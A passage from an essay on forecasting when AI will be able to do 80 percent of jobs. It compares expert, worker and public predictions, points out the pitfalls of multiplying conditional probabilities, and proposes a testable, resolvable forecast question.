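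The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same round, the median expert predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, only 18 minutes below the year-end forecast. But software tasks are only a small part of what the AGI question covers, so the panel could be wrong about them and still be right about the occupation that takes AI the longest.

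*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a survey about 80 percent. It reports that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030. This differs from Nilsson's question because the 80 percent is a share of one person's work, not of jobs. If every American worker is right, AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of the work in about 5 percent of jobs by 2030.

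Workers know more about what their jobs involve, while Anthropic's staff know more about AI. But the staff have reasons to believe in their employer's product, and their jobs are unusual. The two groups may disagree partly because of what they already see at work. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of other Americans say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

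Readers in Walsh's survey expected automation sooner than the experts did, but the public now seems to expect it later. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts. For example, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10 percent. Both figures measure adoption, not how much work AI could do alone. The groups are too different to prove that opinion has reversed, but it is no longer safe to assume that the public expects automation sooner than experts do.

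Public predictions, such as those of the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, also often use the figure of 80 percent. Such a prediction could mean that AI can do all of the work in 80 percent of jobs, 80 percent of the work in every job, or 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs. If the jobs are equally large and AI can do none of the remaining work, these come to 80, 80 and 64 percent of all work. But AI can do whole jobs only under the first reading, so a prediction that doesn't specify which reading is meant can't be checked.

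Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has well-known questions on general AI, but they are of little help in forecasting when AI will be able to do a given share of jobs. The main question requires a system to pass a set of tests, including a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car. An AI might pass them all and still be unable to keep a paralegal's job for a month, or it might do most jobs without ever attempting to assemble a model car.

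### Multiplying the conditions

Another way to forecast is to list everything that would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Their conditions include better algorithms, cheap computing, capable robots, enough chips and electricity, and no war or pandemic that derails progress.

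When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of many conditions, the result is very sensitive to each one. Ten conditions at 60 percent each give 0.6 percent. At 80 percent each they give 11 percent, and at 90 percent, 35 percent. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every condition will therefore be far too pessimistic about the result.

The usual objection is that the conditions are not independent. Multiplying is still valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions have been met, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present theirs in that way. The real dispute is over whether anyone can estimate such numbers well. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress turns out to be fast. If it is fast, each of ten conditions has a 90 percent chance of being met, and if it is slow, each has a 10 percent chance. Looked at alone, every condition has a probability of 50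 percent, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.1 percent. But the true probability that all ten are met is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 17 percent,

which is almost 180 times higher. The correct factors are 50 percent for the first condition, 82 percent for the second, 89 percent for the third and about 90 percent for each of the rest, because every condition that is met makes it more likely that progress is fast. To get this right, a forecaster considering the tenth condition has to imagine a world in which nine surprising things have already happened. It is much easier to picture the present world each time and write down 50 percent.

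A list of conditions can also include some that aren't necessary. For example, an economic transformation would need factories that can build robots by the million, but Nilsson's question doesn't require them. A probability for transformative AGI is therefore too low to use for a job-share benchmark that measures only feasibility, even if every factor in it is correct.

Listing the conditions makes forecasters consider factors such as robots and electricity, which they might overlook if they simply named a year. The list also shows which condition two forecasters disagree about. The method seems better suited to finding such disagreements than to producing a final number.

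### A question that could be resolved

None of these forecasts answers a question about 80 percent of jobs that someone could later mark right or wrong. Here is one that could be:

*In what year will AI first be able to do at least 80 percent of the jobs that people in the United States held in 2025?*

- Unit: an O\*NET occupation. AI is tested on 30 complete working weeks, drawn at random from people in that occupation, with the physical work, messages and interruptions included. Any number of AI systems may share the work, but no person may help.
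- Weights: the number of people employed in each occupation.
- Standard: people who would use or pay for the work judge the results without knowing who produced them. The occupation counts if they accept AI's weeks at least as often as those of a second professional who did the same work, and if AI costs at most five times as much.
- Reference year: 2025, for the list of occupations, the employment figures and the quality of human work.
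- Reserved jobs: laws and customs that keep a job for people don't matter, but a job that only a human can do by definition counts as one AI can't do.
- Judge: an organisation with no stake in an AI company, chosen in advance. Every two years it tests 246 occupations, drawn with probability proportional to employment. The question resolves to the first year in which 80 percent of them pass, provided that 80 percent pass in the next round too.

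The test uses whole weeks of work rather than single assignments because an AI can succeed at most assignments and still fail at the job. The second round makes a lucky pass less likely. If the true share were 76 percent, a sample of 246 occupations would reach 80 percent about 7 times in 100, but two samples in a row would do so only about once in 200 (ignoring errors in judging single occupations). The second professionals would work about 7,400 weeks per round, costing $11 million at $1,500 a week. Building the physical test sites would probably cost much more, though the judge could drop an occupation as soon as AI had clearly failed it.

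The question also needs a substitute judge in case testing stops before AI reaches 80 percent. A panel could then decide by majority vote under the same rules, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI. Forecasters should give the probability that a majority votes yes, not the share of panelists they expect to vote yes. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had presented the answer to another question, about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, as a plain probability. After criticism, it corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose that scenario. Someone certain of that 23 percent would put the chance of a majority at zero.

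Half the forecasters should give years for fixed probabilities, and half should give probabilities for fixed years. Both groups should be able to answer "never". All of them should also forecast when AI will be able to do 80 percent of working hours, to show how asking about jobs affects the answers. The first round of tests should come before the forecasts, because the researchers surveyed in 2018 had to guess the current share as well as the future one.
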